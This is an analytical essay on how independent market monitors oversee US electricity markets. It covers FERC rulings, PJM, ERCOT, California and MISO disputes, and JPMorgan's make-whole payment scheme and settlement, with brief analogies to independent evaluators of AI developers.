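- an operator could use mitigation to punish members that oppose its plans
- monitors learn how companies behave by dealing with their offers every day
- a skilled monitor with some discretion deters sellers from experimenting with new tricks, which a fixed formula might miss

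Other objections were practical. New York's operator estimated that it would need five to eight more employees. Potomac Economics, which had built software for the job, said that operators would have to duplicate skills that monitors would need to keep anyway. It suggested that operators replace offers before the auction and monitors supply the reference levels. FERC largely adopted this division of labor, which is still in place.

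FERC also told operators to leave as little discretion as possible in their mitigation rules, so that neither the operators nor their monitors could favor particular companies.

The compromise only partly separates the two jobs. A monitor that calculates a reference level has considerable influence over the resulting price, and later reports on whether that price was competitive. FERC's reasoning was also somewhat uneven. It dismissed industrial customers' claim that operators preferred to leave offers alone, citing a lack of evidence, but in the same order it restricted monitors because of a conflict and said it needed no evidence of abuse to do so. FERC did, however, count the operators' conflict as a reason to leave monitors a substantial role. It also relied on monitors to refer operators that mitigated too little, but a group of state regulators from the MISO region had already objected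 that a confidential referral was a weak remedy.

The worry about self-review applies to AI with little adjustment. An evaluator that helps a developer design its safeguards will find it harder to report that those safeguards don't work.

### Taking the grid operator to FERC

Unlike a referral, a complaint under section 206 of the Federal Power Act starts a public case that others can join and in which the complainant must show that a rate or rule is unjust. PJM tried to stop its monitor from filing some of these complaints against PJM.

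The dispute began with fuel cost policies. In February 2017 FERC said that disagreements between PJM and its monitor about a policy belonged before FERC and its judges "in response to a complaint when appropriate". PJM asked FERC to confirm that this did not allow the monitor to file a complaint against PJM for approving a policy, accepting an offer or declining to impose a penalty.

PJM argued that the only complaint its tariff expressly allowed the monitor to file was one over a seller's offer in the capacity auction. It said that a wider right would make the referral process pointless and put PJM's board in an impossible position, since the board would be paying for both sides of the case with its members' money. PJM also pointed to a 2018 ruling in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the monitor join an appeal because the monitor lacked a legal interest of its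 own.

The monitor answered that FERC's procedures let "any person" file a complaint, and that the board held the monitor's contract but did not supervise its work. Ohio's consumer advocate added that in some disputes, only the monitor would have the confidential information needed to file in time.

FERC refused PJM's request in April 2019. The tariff lets the monitor "file a petition or initiate other regulatory proceedings" when a company uses an offer or cost that may involve market power, and it does not limit whom the monitor may name. PJM could be named because it approves the fuel cost policies. The court ruling did not matter, since agencies can hear people who would have no standing in court. PJM asked for a rehearing, and FERC ruled against it again in its *Order on Rehearing* (2019), issued that August. FERC also deleted a provision that would have confidentially referred disputes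 over whether an offer complied with a policy to FERC's enforcement office.

FERC was not persuaded that the board had a disabling conflict of interest, because the board had already been able to handle the monitor's protests against PJM's proposals. That seems to be the right reading of the tariff. Still, directors who have just spent a year defending against a case the monitor brought will then consider its next budget.

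FERC based its ruling on the wording of PJM's tariff and expressly left open whether monitors have a general right to complain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019), a law firm's commentary, suggested that the ruling might still strengthen monitors in other regions. Commissioner Richard Glick went further than the ruling in a separate opinion, saying that a monitor's complaint may often be the quickest and most effective way to fix a bad rule, and that confidential referrals cannot fully replace a public case.

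PJM's monitor had filed complaints against PJM before. In January 2014 it asked FERC to apply stricter rules to customers who earn money by promising to cut their use of power. FERC rejected the request more than two years later in its *Order on Complaint* (2016). In February 2019 the monitor challenged a cap on capacity offers. More than two years later, FERC granted the complaint in its *Order Granting Complaints and Ordering Additional Briefing* (2021), but still asked for further arguments. A right to complain is useful when a bad rule will last for years, but at this pace it would be of little help to an evaluator who objected to an AI model release planned for next month.

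### Texas: a monitor that the regulator chooses

The Public Utility Commission of Texas selects the state's power market monitor, but the grid operator, ERCOT, pays for it out of the fee it charges to run the grid. Section 39.1515 of the Texas Utilities Code, which the legislature added in 2005, requires ERCOT to sign a contract with the monitor the commission selects. ERCOT must also give the monitor's staff full access to ERCOT's main control center and to its records on operations, payments and reliability.

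The commission supervises the monitor and writes the rules on its duties, funding, staffing and ethics. The monitor reports potential manipulation directly to the commission, and its staff may discuss anything with the commission's staff. As in the FERC markets, the monitor has no enforcement powers.

This arrangement addresses the complaint that a grid operator picks its own monitor, without needing a separate source of money. It would be easy to apply to AI, with a developer paying an evaluator that a public agency had chosen. Its weakness is that a Texas monitor that thinks the commission has made a mistake has to criticize the body that selected it, and it cannot take the matter to FERC, which has no role in Texas. PJM's monitor at least has a regulator that did not choose it and does not set its budget.

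### Two boards for California's monitor

California's internal monitor reports to the grid operator's board and can approach any director at any time. A committee of at least two directors approves the monitor's budget and senior appointments. A representative of the wider western market sits on the committee but has no vote.

This arrangement is becoming awkward because the California ISO now runs markets for utilities in other western states. AB 825, a 2025 California law, provides for an independent regional organization to govern those markets, and planners are working out how it should oversee the monitor. Under a 2026 draft proposal from the Western Interstate Energy Board, the monitor would report its findings to the boards of both the new organization and the California ISO. The two boards would have equal numbers of seats on the oversight committee and share decisions about hiring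 the monitor's senior managers.

The monitor would remain inside the California ISO, partly because the ISO needs one to keep its federal status and partly because the ISO's board would keep control of some of the markets the monitor watches. The change would require amending the tariff.

Having two boards should make it harder for either to punish the monitor, and the regional board would have less reason to defend California's interests. But the boards might deadlock over an appointment, and the draft leaves the details of joint hiring to a later agreement. The draft also recommends telling both boards about market-related referrals to FERC, which is harmless when a referral concerns a trader but would warn the California ISO if the ISO itself were under suspicion.

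Although California's monitor has access to the board, it has not historically started cases at FERC or the state utility commission. It does regularly join cases that others have opened. Suing an employer is presumably more awkward than suing a client, although the experience of PJM's monitor shows that suing a client is awkward too.

AB 825 also requires that the regional board have access to independent analysis of how market changes affect consumers' costs, which is close to the duty TAPS failed to get FERC to add in 2008. The draft would give this work to a separate market expert who reports to the regional board. The expert would rely largely on studies by the California ISO's own analysts but would be responsible for the conclusions. The current expert works part-time, and the draft suggests making the job full-time or hiring a second person.

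## Corrections that power market monitors brought about

A market monitor's work can lead to a correction in three ways. The grid operator can replace an offer before the auction sets a price, FERC can punish a company that the monitor refers to it, or FERC can change a bad rule. Replacing an offer takes minutes or hours. By contrast, FERC took almost three years to settle with JPMorgan over its bids in California and Michigan, and a rule change that PJM's monitor requested in 2019 spent four and a half years at FERC and in court.

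### Replacing offers during the auction

PJM caps few offers in its energy markets. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), PJM capped offers at cost in 1.5 percent of unit hours (one generating unit running for one hour) in the real-time market and 2.2 percent in the day-ahead market in 2025, up from 1.0 and 0.2 percent in 2018.

These low shares understate how often sellers had market power. On 348 days in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, the day-ahead market could not have met demand if some group of three suppliers had all withheld their power. But PJM caps energy offers mainly to deal with local problems, so market power across the whole region does not trigger a cap. The monitor thinks that where the caps did apply, they kept many plants with lasting local market power from raising prices significantly.

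The monitor also says that flaws in the process still let some sellers exploit their local position. An owner can file a market offer with less flexible terms than the plant's cost-based offer, such as a longer minimum run time. In 2025, plants that failed the day-ahead test ran on such offers for 28 percent of their unit hours. PJM has approval for a better process but cannot use it until it upgrades its software. The upgrades are years late and have no firm completion date.

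At least one plant that set the real-time price in 2025 had a markup of more than $900 per megawatt-hour. But averaged over the year, markups lowered the price by 16 cents because many owners offered power below their stated costs. Those stated costs can include the extra 10 percent that PJM allows, so the average somewhat understates markups over actual costs.

Mitigation is much more common in the capacity market. According to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report*, the whole region failed the three pivotal supplier test, so PJM applied mitigation to every existing plant, using the lower of the owner's offer and the plant's approved cap. The monitor still judged the auction's results uncompetitive, so capping offers evidently does not fix every problem an auction can have.

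Because the monitor reviews costs beforehand and PJM applies fixed rules, mitigation is quick but catches only the kinds of abuse that the rule writers expected. The tests flag offers that are too high, but JPMorgan's most profitable trick began with unusually low offers.

### How JPMorgan made money from unprofitable plants

When JPMorgan bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it got the right to sell the output of several gas-fired plants in Southern California. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. JPMorgan owed about $170 million a year in rent for them. In January 2010 it also took on two units at Huntington Beach, partly to learn how the California market worked, and lost money on them for eight months.

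That September, JPMorgan's traders began to exploit make-whole payments, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which sets out facts that the bank admitted. The operator makes these payments to cover the difference when a plant it has told to run earns less in the auction than its owner's asking price. They are meant to be fair to owners who bid in good faith. California's operator calculated the payment from the asking price, which could be well above the plant's actual costs.

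The scheme had several steps:

1. JPMorgan asked the highest price the tariff allowed for a unit's minimum output. At Huntington Beach this was $8,199 an hour for 91 MW, or about $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the estimated cost.
2. For the rest of the unit's output, up to about 225 MW, it bid minus $30. In other words, it offered to pay the operator to take the power.
3. At full output the two prices averaged less than $19 per megawatt-hour, so the operator's software often picked the unit to run the next day.
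4. In the real-time market, JPMorgan then offered to buy back the extra power at slightly above the expected price. The operator usually accepted and told the unit to run at its minimum.
5. Running at the minimum set one factor in the make-whole formula to zero. This largely canceled the deduction that the negative bids would have caused, and it let JPMorgan keep its market revenue on top of the full $90.

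On September 22, 2010, one of the units earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on fuel and other running costs, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over the six months to March 10, 2011, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. In October 2010, the traders sent executives an optimistic projection that the California plants could make $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent, if the bids kept working.

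### The monitor's questions

California's monitor called JPMorgan in March and April 2011 to ask about the bids. The traders said they wanted to respond to real-time prices and have the operator select their units, but they did not mention make-whole payments.

The monitor also asked JPMorgan why it had used negative bids when agreeing to accept the market price would also have got the units selected. JPMorgan replied that it could not know what it would be paid and that it might be too little. It did not mention that accepting the market price would have made the units ineligible for make-whole payments. JPMorgan had agreed to accept the market price for other units in the first months of the year.

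The monitor asked JPMorgan in late March, and again in May, for the spreadsheets it used to work out whether the units were profitable. In June the company sent accounting reports that the traders did not use. It did not send the trading desk's daily estimates, which one trader did consult, until October 18, nearly seven months after the first request. The grid operator fined JPMorgan $486,000 for the delay, about what one unit would earn in four days at its September 22 rate.

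FERC also had a stronger response available, because its rules forbid sellers to give false or misleading information to FERC, a grid operator or a market monitor (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Suspends JP Morgan's Market-Based Rate Authority Over California Investigation*, 2012). In September 2012 FERC ordered JPMorgan to show why its answers had not broken this rule. JPMorgan insisted that it had made an honest mistake (Goldberg, *FERC Suspends JPMorgan's Market-Based Rate Authorization*, 2012). In November FERC found that JPMorgan had broken the rule and suspended its right to sell at market rates for six months from April 1, 2013.

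In practice, this penalty was closer to six months of compulsory mitigation than to a ban. FERC's *Order Accepting Compliance Filing* (2013) records that the operator replaced suspended sellers' bids with bids based on estimated costs. The Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan's California energy dealings draw more fire* described the penalty as a ban on selling in the state's auctions and called it one of the most stringent FERC had.

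This rule may be the part of the JPMorgan case most worth copying for AI. It made it an offense in itself to mislead a monitor, so FERC could act on the misleading answers eight months before it resolved the manipulation case. An evaluator protected only by a contract with the developer would have recourse against evasive answers only if the contract covered them and someone was willing to enforce it.

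### Closing one loophole at a time

While the monitor waited for the spreadsheets, the grid operators rewrote their rules. They made four emergency filings over JPMorgan's bids in 2011 and 2012, and California's operator made a fifth filing that asked FERC for a fast decision. FERC approved all five. The emergency filings could take effect from the day the operator submitted them, so JPMorgan gained nothing from the weeks FERC spent considering them.

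| Date | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2010 | JPMorgan | Begins the scheme at Huntington Beach |
| March 25, 2011 | California ISO | Files a rule change to block it |
| Early April 2011 | JPMorgan | Begins a new scheme based on bids around midnight |
| May 4, 2011 | FERC | Approves California's first rule change |
| July 12, 2011 | FERC | Approves a MISO rule change |
| August 19, 2011 | FERC | Approves another California change and opens a formal investigation, after several referrals from the two monitors |
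| March 2012 | JPMorgan | Resumes similar strategies after eight months of bidding at cost |
| October 2012 | FERC | Approves a further California change and opens a second formal investigation |
| July 30, 2013 | FERC | Approves the settlement |

The midnight scheme shows why one rule change was not enough. The California software planned each day separately. JPMorgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of one day, and the software scheduled its units to run at high output. JPMorgan then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day, when the market price was about $12. The units could not stop at once, so the operator had to keep buying their power at $999 while they slowed down. From April 1 to June 18, JPMorgan collected about $26 million in make-whole payments.

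JPMorgan used 12 strategies in all, and it began ten of them while FERC's enforcement staff were already investigating.

Not all of JPMorgan's bidding schemes worked. In Michigan, on a Saturday afternoon in October 2010, the traders learned that the grid operator, MISO, had selected their plant to run for the last four hours of Sunday. They then changed Monday's bid, raising the plant's minimum run from four hours to 20 and its price for the first 14 hours from $80 to $1,000. MISO would have owed about $2.5 million for power that took $123,000 of gas to produce, but one of its own operators blocked the payment. JPMorgan's compliance staff had written the day before that a 20-hour minimum violated MISO's tariff.

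The monitors identified the pattern, questioned the company and referred it to FERC. The grid operators wrote the rule changes and stopped the Michigan payment. FERC approved the changes, ran the investigations and obtained the money. Usually, only an AI company itself could change its internal rules within days.

### The settlement

JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million civil penalty to the US Treasury and $125 million in alleged unjust profits and interest. Of the $125 million, $124 million went to ratepayers in California and $1 million to ratepayers in MISO. JPMorgan also gave up its claims to further payments, hired outside lawyers to review its procedures and promised annual compliance reports for three years. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. The agreement released its employees from liability as well, so none of the traders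 faced a FERC penalty.

The total was a little over three times the sum JPMorgan gave back. If that sum was close to JPMorgan's real gains, a company that cared only about money would still profit on average as long as its chance of getting caught was below about 30 percent. This rough calculation ignores lawyers' fees and bad publicity, but it shows that a penalty of this size deters abuse only if monitors find a substantial share of it.

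### The cap on capacity offers in PJM

PJM's capacity prices could be too high without anyone breaking a rule, because since 2015 PJM had accepted any capacity offer at or below a default cap without checking the plant's costs. PJM's monitor complained to FERC on February 21, 2019, that the cap was far too high, and consumer advocates filed a similar complaint that April.

The D.C. Circuit's *Vistra Corp. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) explains how PJM calculated it. Plants that have sold capacity pay a penalty if they fail to perform in an emergency, and the money goes as bonuses to plants that do more than they promised, including those that promised nothing. An owner who sells capacity therefore gives up a chance of bonuses. The cap was an estimate of what that chance was worth:

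cap = E × (C ÷ P) × B

E is the number of five-minute emergency intervals expected in a year. C is the cost of a new plant minus what it would earn elsewhere in the market, and P is the number of intervals used to set the penalty, so C ÷ P is the penalty for missing one interval. B measures how well plants have performed in recent emergencies. PJM set both E and P at 360 intervals, or 30 hours, so they canceled out and left a cap of C × B.

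PJM had based the 360 intervals on 2014, the year of an exceptional cold spell known as the polar vortex, and had added seven hours as a precaution. There were no emergency intervals in 2015, 2016 or 2017, and only 24 in 2018. Suppose a new plant costs $300 per megawatt-day and B is 0.8. The cap is then $240 if E is 360, but $16 if E is 24 and the penalty is unchanged.

As a result, almost no suppliers had their costs checked. About 99 percent of the offers subject to the cap were at or below it, and fewer than 1 percent of suppliers asked for an individual review. The monitor estimated that this method had inflated capacity prices by as much as 15.3 percent, S&P Global reported.

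PJM asked FERC to dismiss the complaint, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. In March 2021, 25 months after the monitor filed, FERC ruled that the figure of 360 was no longer just and reasonable and asked the parties what should replace the cap.

The suppliers wanted to keep the cap and correct its inputs by lowering the expected number of emergencies and raising the penalty for each. But raising the penalty means lowering P. If E and P both fall to 24, they still cancel out and the cap stays at $240. PJM and the consumer advocates each proposed alternatives, but FERC found that these would leave more offers unreviewed and relied on past auctions in which mitigation had been weak.

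In September 2021, FERC chose the monitor's proposal, which abolished the general cap. An owner now has to justify an individual cap based on the costs it would avoid by not selling capacity, minus its expected earnings from the energy market. It can also use a standard cost figure for its type of plant.

This gave the monitor much more to review, in a market where FERC had once decided that it had too much power. In *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, a dissent from FERC's later order confirming the decision, Danly (2022) objected that the monitor could impose its own view of costs and risks on any offer it considered unsupported, with PJM settling disputes. He had a point about the monitor's influence, but PJM makes the final decision on each offer, and the old cap had left both PJM and the monitor with almost nothing to review.

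The suppliers appealed, arguing that FERC had not properly explained why it scrapped the cap, that owners needed room to price risks such as labor disputes and bad weather, and that the monitor's role violated their legal right to set their own rates. The court rejected all three arguments on August 15, 2023. It accepted FERC's concern that letting sellers price every possible misfortune would make consumers bear all of the risk. It also agreed with FERC that an offer is only an input to the auction, so limiting offers doesn't take away a seller's right to set its rates.

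In court, the grid operator PJM argued on the suppliers' side, and its own monitor argued on FERC's. The judges checked only whether FERC had considered the evidence and explained its decision, not whether the monitor's proposal was the best one. The monitor supplied the evidence and the winning remedy, but it could not have made PJM accept either.

### A complaint that failed in 2026

Four years after winning the case on the cap at FERC, the monitor filed another about data centers, Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025), on November 25. Bloomberg Government's *Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to Reject Data Centers* (2025) reported that PJM was proposing to connect large data centers even though this would at times require blackouts for them or for other customers. The monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add such customers only when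 it can serve them reliably, and to make PJM write this rule into its tariff.

The monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers had added $23.1 billion to the cost of three capacity auctions, the last of which fell 6,517 MW short of the reliability requirement.

FERC unanimously denied the complaint on March 23, 2026, within four months of its filing. It held that the monitor had not shown that PJM's tariff was unjust or that PJM was breaking any rule. *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary by the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), quotes FERC as saying that the complaint was procedurally inadequate but raised "very important issues." FERC pointed to other proceedings in which PJM was already working on the problem.

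FERC could check the 2019 complaint more easily than the 2025 one, because the monitor could compare the 360 intervals in PJM's formula with the handful that had occurred. In 2025 the monitor asked FERC to recognize a power that PJM's rules did not clearly state. Many objections by an AI evaluator would probably resemble the 2025 complaint, because there are still few written rules about what a developer may do with an unreleased model.

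### What case records cannot show

Case records cover only conduct that somebody noticed. JPMorgan's main scheme was relatively easy to notice, since the California operator was itself paying tens of millions of dollars to plants that had hardly run before. A seller that invents a breakdown, or profits through a contract in another market, is harder to detect. Referrals are secret, and the public has also seen less of the process since May 2019, when FERC stopped publishing notices of alleged violations while investigations were still open, as Troutman Energy Report noted.

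Deterrence is just as hard to measure from cases. PJM's low rate of offer capping might mean that sellers behave well because they expect to be capped, or that few of them would gain from a high offer. JPMorgan's behavior is also ambiguous. It bid at cost from July 2011 to February 2012, with a formal investigation open for most of that time. The investigation may have deterred it, but it was also assessing new strategies, some of which it then used.

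Some abuses would have come to light even without a monitor. FERC now runs its own surveillance. According to Crowell & Moring's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities*, it increases this surveillance during price spikes and extreme weather, when it may collect data from a major futures exchange. In 2010 FERC did not yet have its continuous feed of auction data, so it probably depended more on monitors then. Even so, California's operator would presumably have questioned the make-whole payments eventually, and a MISO operator stopped the abuse in Michigan.

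The monitor's contribution is clearer in the dispute over the capacity cap. Consumer advocates brought much the same complaint within two months, so FERC would probably have had to consider the cap even without the monitor's complaint. But the advocates proposed a different remedy, which FERC thought would leave more offers unchecked than the monitor's would.

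## Disputes with grid operators and warnings not acted on

PJM's monitor was free to argue against PJM in the capacity case partly because it was no longer part of PJM. Until 2008 the monitoring unit was a PJM department headed by the economist Joseph Bowring. He left to set up Monitoring Analytics after a public dispute with PJM's managers.

### Bowring's accusations against PJM

In the first week of April 2007, PJM announced that it would reorganize its monitoring and probably hire an outside firm. Later that week, at a FERC conference, Bowring accused PJM's managers of interfering with his work, in a statement that the economist Michael Giberson quoted at length in *Pjm Market Monitor Reports Interference from Management*. Bowring said managers had ordered him to change his annual report, kept him from showing a committee of PJM's members an analysis the managers disagreed with, and delayed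 another report. In his view, PJM treated the monitor as an employee who had to obey the chain of command.

Consumer advocates, electric cooperatives and state regulators filed two complaints within weeks. FERC demanded evidence from both sides and received more than 2,700 pages. The findings in its *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) make most of the incidents look more ambiguous than Bowring's statement did.

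The dispute over the annual report concerned the market for regulation, the moment-to-moment adjustments that keep the grid's frequency steady. Bowring had revised a draft to conclude that this market lacked structural competition. He said that PJM's chief operating officer, Audrey Zibelman, ordered him to remove the new section and repeated the order in an email. FERC read the email and found no such order. Zibelman had complained that Bowring bypassed PJM's internal review, and suggested that he go over the analysis with two senior employees who had doubts about it. The published report kept the analysis, but Bowring replaced his conclusion with a promise to make a recommendation later.

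Other incidents were smaller:

- Two of the unit's analysts moved to the department that ran the markets, and its full-time staff fell from 15 in 2004 to 13 in 2007. Bowring thought PJM was weakening the unit. FERC thought the two had taken jobs that suited their expertise, and they still spent 30 percent of their time on monitoring.
- PJM considered letting the head of the markets department decide who could read or change the monitor's database, but had not done so.
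- Managers told Bowring to send questions about the new capacity rules through the same executive, not to PJM's outside lawyers.
- Bowring wanted PJM to ask FERC to end one plant's exemption from offer caps, and PJM declined.

FERC ruled that none of this violated the tariff, which promised the unit adequate resources but made it answerable to PJM's president as well as the board. FERC also noted that Bowring had not alleged a violation in his evidence, but had said only that he feared PJM's actions would escalate into one. In January 2007 he had told a FERC employee by email that PJM had broken the tariff, but when FERC's staff asked whether he wanted to make a formal referral, he was unwilling. His unwillingness is weak evidence that PJM had done nothing wrong, since he would have been accusing his employer.

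FERC never held a hearing with witnesses, so it did not establish whether Zibelman had ordered the cut. When the complainants objected, FERC replied in 2008 that the question no longer mattered because the parties had settled. It also defended PJM's right to review its own employees' reports, noting that the board had been unhappy about earlier delays in publishing them. RTO Insider reported that state regulators thought the inquiry was inadequate.

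Still, FERC concluded that the tension could prevent the monitor from doing its job, and it required any settlement to make the unit report only to the board. The December 2007 settlement gave Bowring's new firm a six-year contract and a first annual budget of $9,276,712, funded by a separate charge on PJM's customers. FERC would rule on budget disputes. PJM could end the contract only if FERC agreed that doing so was justified and approved a process for choosing a successor, and only after that process had produced one.

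These terms probably protected the monitor more than the move out of PJM did. PJM itself had proposed using an outside firm and guaranteeing the existing monitor only two years, while several state officials had wanted to keep an internal unit that reported to the board. An AI developer could likewise hire an outside evaluator on a short contract, call it independent, and still replace it quickly.

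### The monitors that Southwest Power Pool dismissed

Southwest Power Pool (SPP) kept its monitoring unit in-house. Two former members told RTO Insider that SPP had interfered with the unit's autonomy and fired them for voicing their concerns. RTO Insider also found that, until about 18 months before its investigation, the unit had generally filed testimony with FERC only as part of SPP's own filings.

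FERC spent 13 months auditing the arrangement. In its 2016 report, it found that SPP's executives had been "inappropriately involved" in evaluating the unit's director, approving its budget and adjusting its staff's pay, according to Utility Dive. The executives also attended the unit's meetings with the board committee that oversaw it. Eight years earlier, Order No. 719 had required operators to keep managers from supervising monitors.

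SPP pointed out that the auditors had found no case of executives exerting improper influence and had not recommended hiring an outside firm. It said the audit had validated its structure. The oversight committee accepted every recommendation, including that it approve the unit's budget itself and that bonuses depend on monitoring work, not on SPP's approval. SPP had made many of the changes before FERC published the report.

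An analyst who drops a criticism without being asked leaves no evidence for an auditor to find, so the absence of proven influence is less reassuring than SPP suggested. FERC also ended its inquiry without interviewing Joshua W. Martin III, a member of the oversight committee. RTO Insider's *PA15-6*, a page of its audit coverage, described him as a key witness. The audit showed that SPP's managers had too much control over the unit, but it did not establish why the two monitors lost their jobs.

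SPP and its monitor also disagreed in good faith about policy. As wind and solar power grew, SPP increasingly had to start and stop gas plants, which wears them out. Nick Brown, SPP's chief executive, said that if the operator ordered a plant to run, it should pay the plant's costs. The monitor replied that owners could not simply name their own costs. An operator that needs plants to run the next day and a monitor that worries about market power will often disagree like this.

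### Texas prices after the February 2021 blackouts

Potomac Economics, the market monitor in Texas, was independent enough to publicly tell the commission that had selected it to correct a very expensive mistake, but the commission refused.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has no capacity auction. It relies on very high prices during shortages to reward owners for having plants available, and in 2021 the cap was $9,000 per megawatt-hour. In the early hours of February 15, during a severe winter storm, ERCOT ordered blackouts because so many power plants and gas facilities had failed. But cutting off customers lowered the demand measured by ERCOT's software, and at times the price fell to about $1,200 while millions of people had no power. The Public Utility Commission of Texas decided that such low prices made no sense in the worst shortage in the state's history and ordered ERCOT to make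 prices reflect the blackouts, so ERCOT set them at the cap.

ERCOT ended the last of the blackouts it had ordered just before midnight on February 17, but it kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on February 19. On March 4 Potomac Economics wrote to the commission that these extra 33 hours went beyond the commission's order, which had tied the high price to the blackouts. It estimated the cost at $16 billion and recommended correcting the prices.

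ERCOT replied that the emergency had not ended with the blackouts. Reserves were still thin, and ERCOT feared that a lower price would encourage large industrial customers to start up again and force it back into blackouts. The commission's chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, objected that companies had already traded and hedged based on the published prices, so a correction would rescue some and might bankrupt others, and the commission could not tell which. The commission did accept another of the monitor's recommendations, to take back payments for reserves that plants had promised but not delivered.

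The $16 billion figure was far more than a correction would move. It applied the difference in price to all the power sold in those hours, but many companies had generated their own power or bought it in advance at a fixed price. A utility that needs 100 MW and produces 90 MW itself pays the market price for only 10 MW. The monitor later estimated that roughly $3 billion to $5 billion would change hands, but most headlines had already used the larger number. The revision did not affect the monitor's argument about the 33 hours.

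The Texas Senate quickly passed a bill to force a correction, but the House did not pass it. D'Andrea resigned in mid-March, after *Texas Monthly* reported that he had assured investors on a private call that he would try to keep the prices in place.

Luminant, a power company that had to buy electricity at the price cap when its own plants fell short, challenged the commission's pricing orders in court. A state appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its authority, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Co.*, and upheld the orders. The court was deciding whether the commission could set the price at the cap at all, and did not rule on whether the monitor was right about the last 33 hours.

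### Whether the Midwest's monitor may review transmission plans

Potomac Economics also monitors MISO, the Midwest grid operator. In December 2024 MISO approved 24 transmission projects with an estimated cost of $21.8 billion. MISO put the benefits at 1.8 to 3.5 times the cost. The monitor argued that MISO had overstated both the need for the new lines and their benefits, and it had to defend its right to raise the subject.

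In May 2025 MISO asked FERC to declare that its tariff limited the monitor's involvement in transmission planning. A ruling for MISO would have let it stop reimbursing the monitor for this work, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Sides with Market Monitor over MISO in Compensation Dispute*. Utilities that own transmission lines, including Ameren, Duke Energy and Entergy, supported MISO, Utility Dive reported. State regulators and consumer advocates opposed it, and other regions' monitors sided with Potomac, according to RTO Insider's *MISO IMM Contends he Should Have Role in Tx Planning Oversight*.

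MISO had a reasonable point. Planning a power line takes years of engineering and involves many parties, and a monitor hired to study auctions does not obviously have the expertise or mandate to repeat that work. But a new line changes which plants compete with each other, so planning directly affects the markets the monitor is supposed to watch.

FERC ruled for the monitor that summer. It found that the tariff "unambiguously" let the monitor analyze any MISO action that affected the markets' competitiveness or efficiency, including transmission planning. FERC's chairman, Mark Christie, praised the monitor for risking his job by raising uncomfortable facts. Commissioner David Rosner also voted for the monitor but wanted him to assess only the results of MISO's planning. Rosner warned that his vote did not create an independent transmission monitor, an idea FERC had recently failed to agree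 on.

Soon after the ruling, on July 30, 2025, utility regulators from several states complained to FERC that MISO had miscalculated the plan's benefits and wrongly approved its lines as Multi-Value Projects, a category whose costs are spread across a wide area. Potomac Economics (2025) asked to join the case in September. RTO Insider's *EL25-109* describes a split among the region's states, with five Republican-led ones seeking to undo the plan. It also reports that a new ratepayer group questioned the monitor's dealings with the complaining regulators. Monitors are supposed to talk to state regulators, so contact alone proves little. But if a monitor helps one side prepare its case, the other side has less reason to treat the monitor's analysis as neutral.

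FERC could rule for the monitor because MISO's tariff described its job broadly. An AI evaluator whose contract listed specific tests of a model would have a harder time objecting to the company's security or its plans for internal use.

### PJM, data centers and the December 2026 auction

The monitor's latest dispute with PJM concerns the electricity that AI uses. PJM's capacity auction buys supply to meet forecast demand up to three years ahead, and utilities expect data centers to add greatly to that demand. In July 2026, prices hit the auction's cap and the shortfall in the reserves PJM wanted still grew, as Howland reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026).

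The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's cost to data centers. It had estimated $23.1 billion for the previous three auctions, bringing the sum to $29.4 billion, or about 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

The monitor's preferred remedy is for new data centers to bring their own generation, matched to their location and pattern of use. Many technology companies and startups prefer flexibility, where data centers would connect sooner and cut their use when power is short. The monitor modeled the addition of 20 gigawatts of data centers, according to Latitude Media. If all of them cut back when asked, other customers would pay about $396 million more a year. If the owners of 10 percent refused, the extra cost would be $5.48 billion, nearly 14 times as much, because the shortfall would push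 the auction into scarcity pricing.

Critics said that the monitor misunderstood flexibility or was hostile to it. Arushi Sharma Frank, who advises a company that sells flexibility software, was more sympathetic. She agreed that PJM's existing programs were inadequate, because PJM cannot send orders to an individual data center or make it comply, but she argued for building a system that could. She had proposed such a system to ERCOT, under which ERCOT would control large data centers much as it controls power plants. The monitor's numbers measure the risk under PJM's present rules, so they are a weaker argument against changing those rules.

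In March, FERC had rejected the monitor's complaint about data centers, but few people there were defending PJM. In July, Commissioner LaCerte called the status quo "untenable" (Howland, *PJM status quo 'untenable'*, 2026). PJM proposed a separate purchase of extra supply, called a backstop procurement, and planned to take offers from September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the procurement. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026).

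PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW in the backstop. Utilities then cut their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, said PJM might need as little as 630 MW. Howland (2026) reported the change in early November in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The next regular auction was due to open on December 9.

In November the monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to delay that auction, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). The monitor estimated that holding the auction with the current forecast would cost customers an extra $5 billion to $10 billion. It wanted PJM to take the forecast data center demand out of the regular auction and buy supply for it separately.

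PJM's board refused on November 25, and two days later eight consumer advocates' offices took the request to FERC, Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026) reported. The two sides disagreed on several points:

| Issue | PJM and its board | Consumer advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Uncertainty about data centers is like other uncertainty that PJM handles routinely | The forecast is outdated and speculative |
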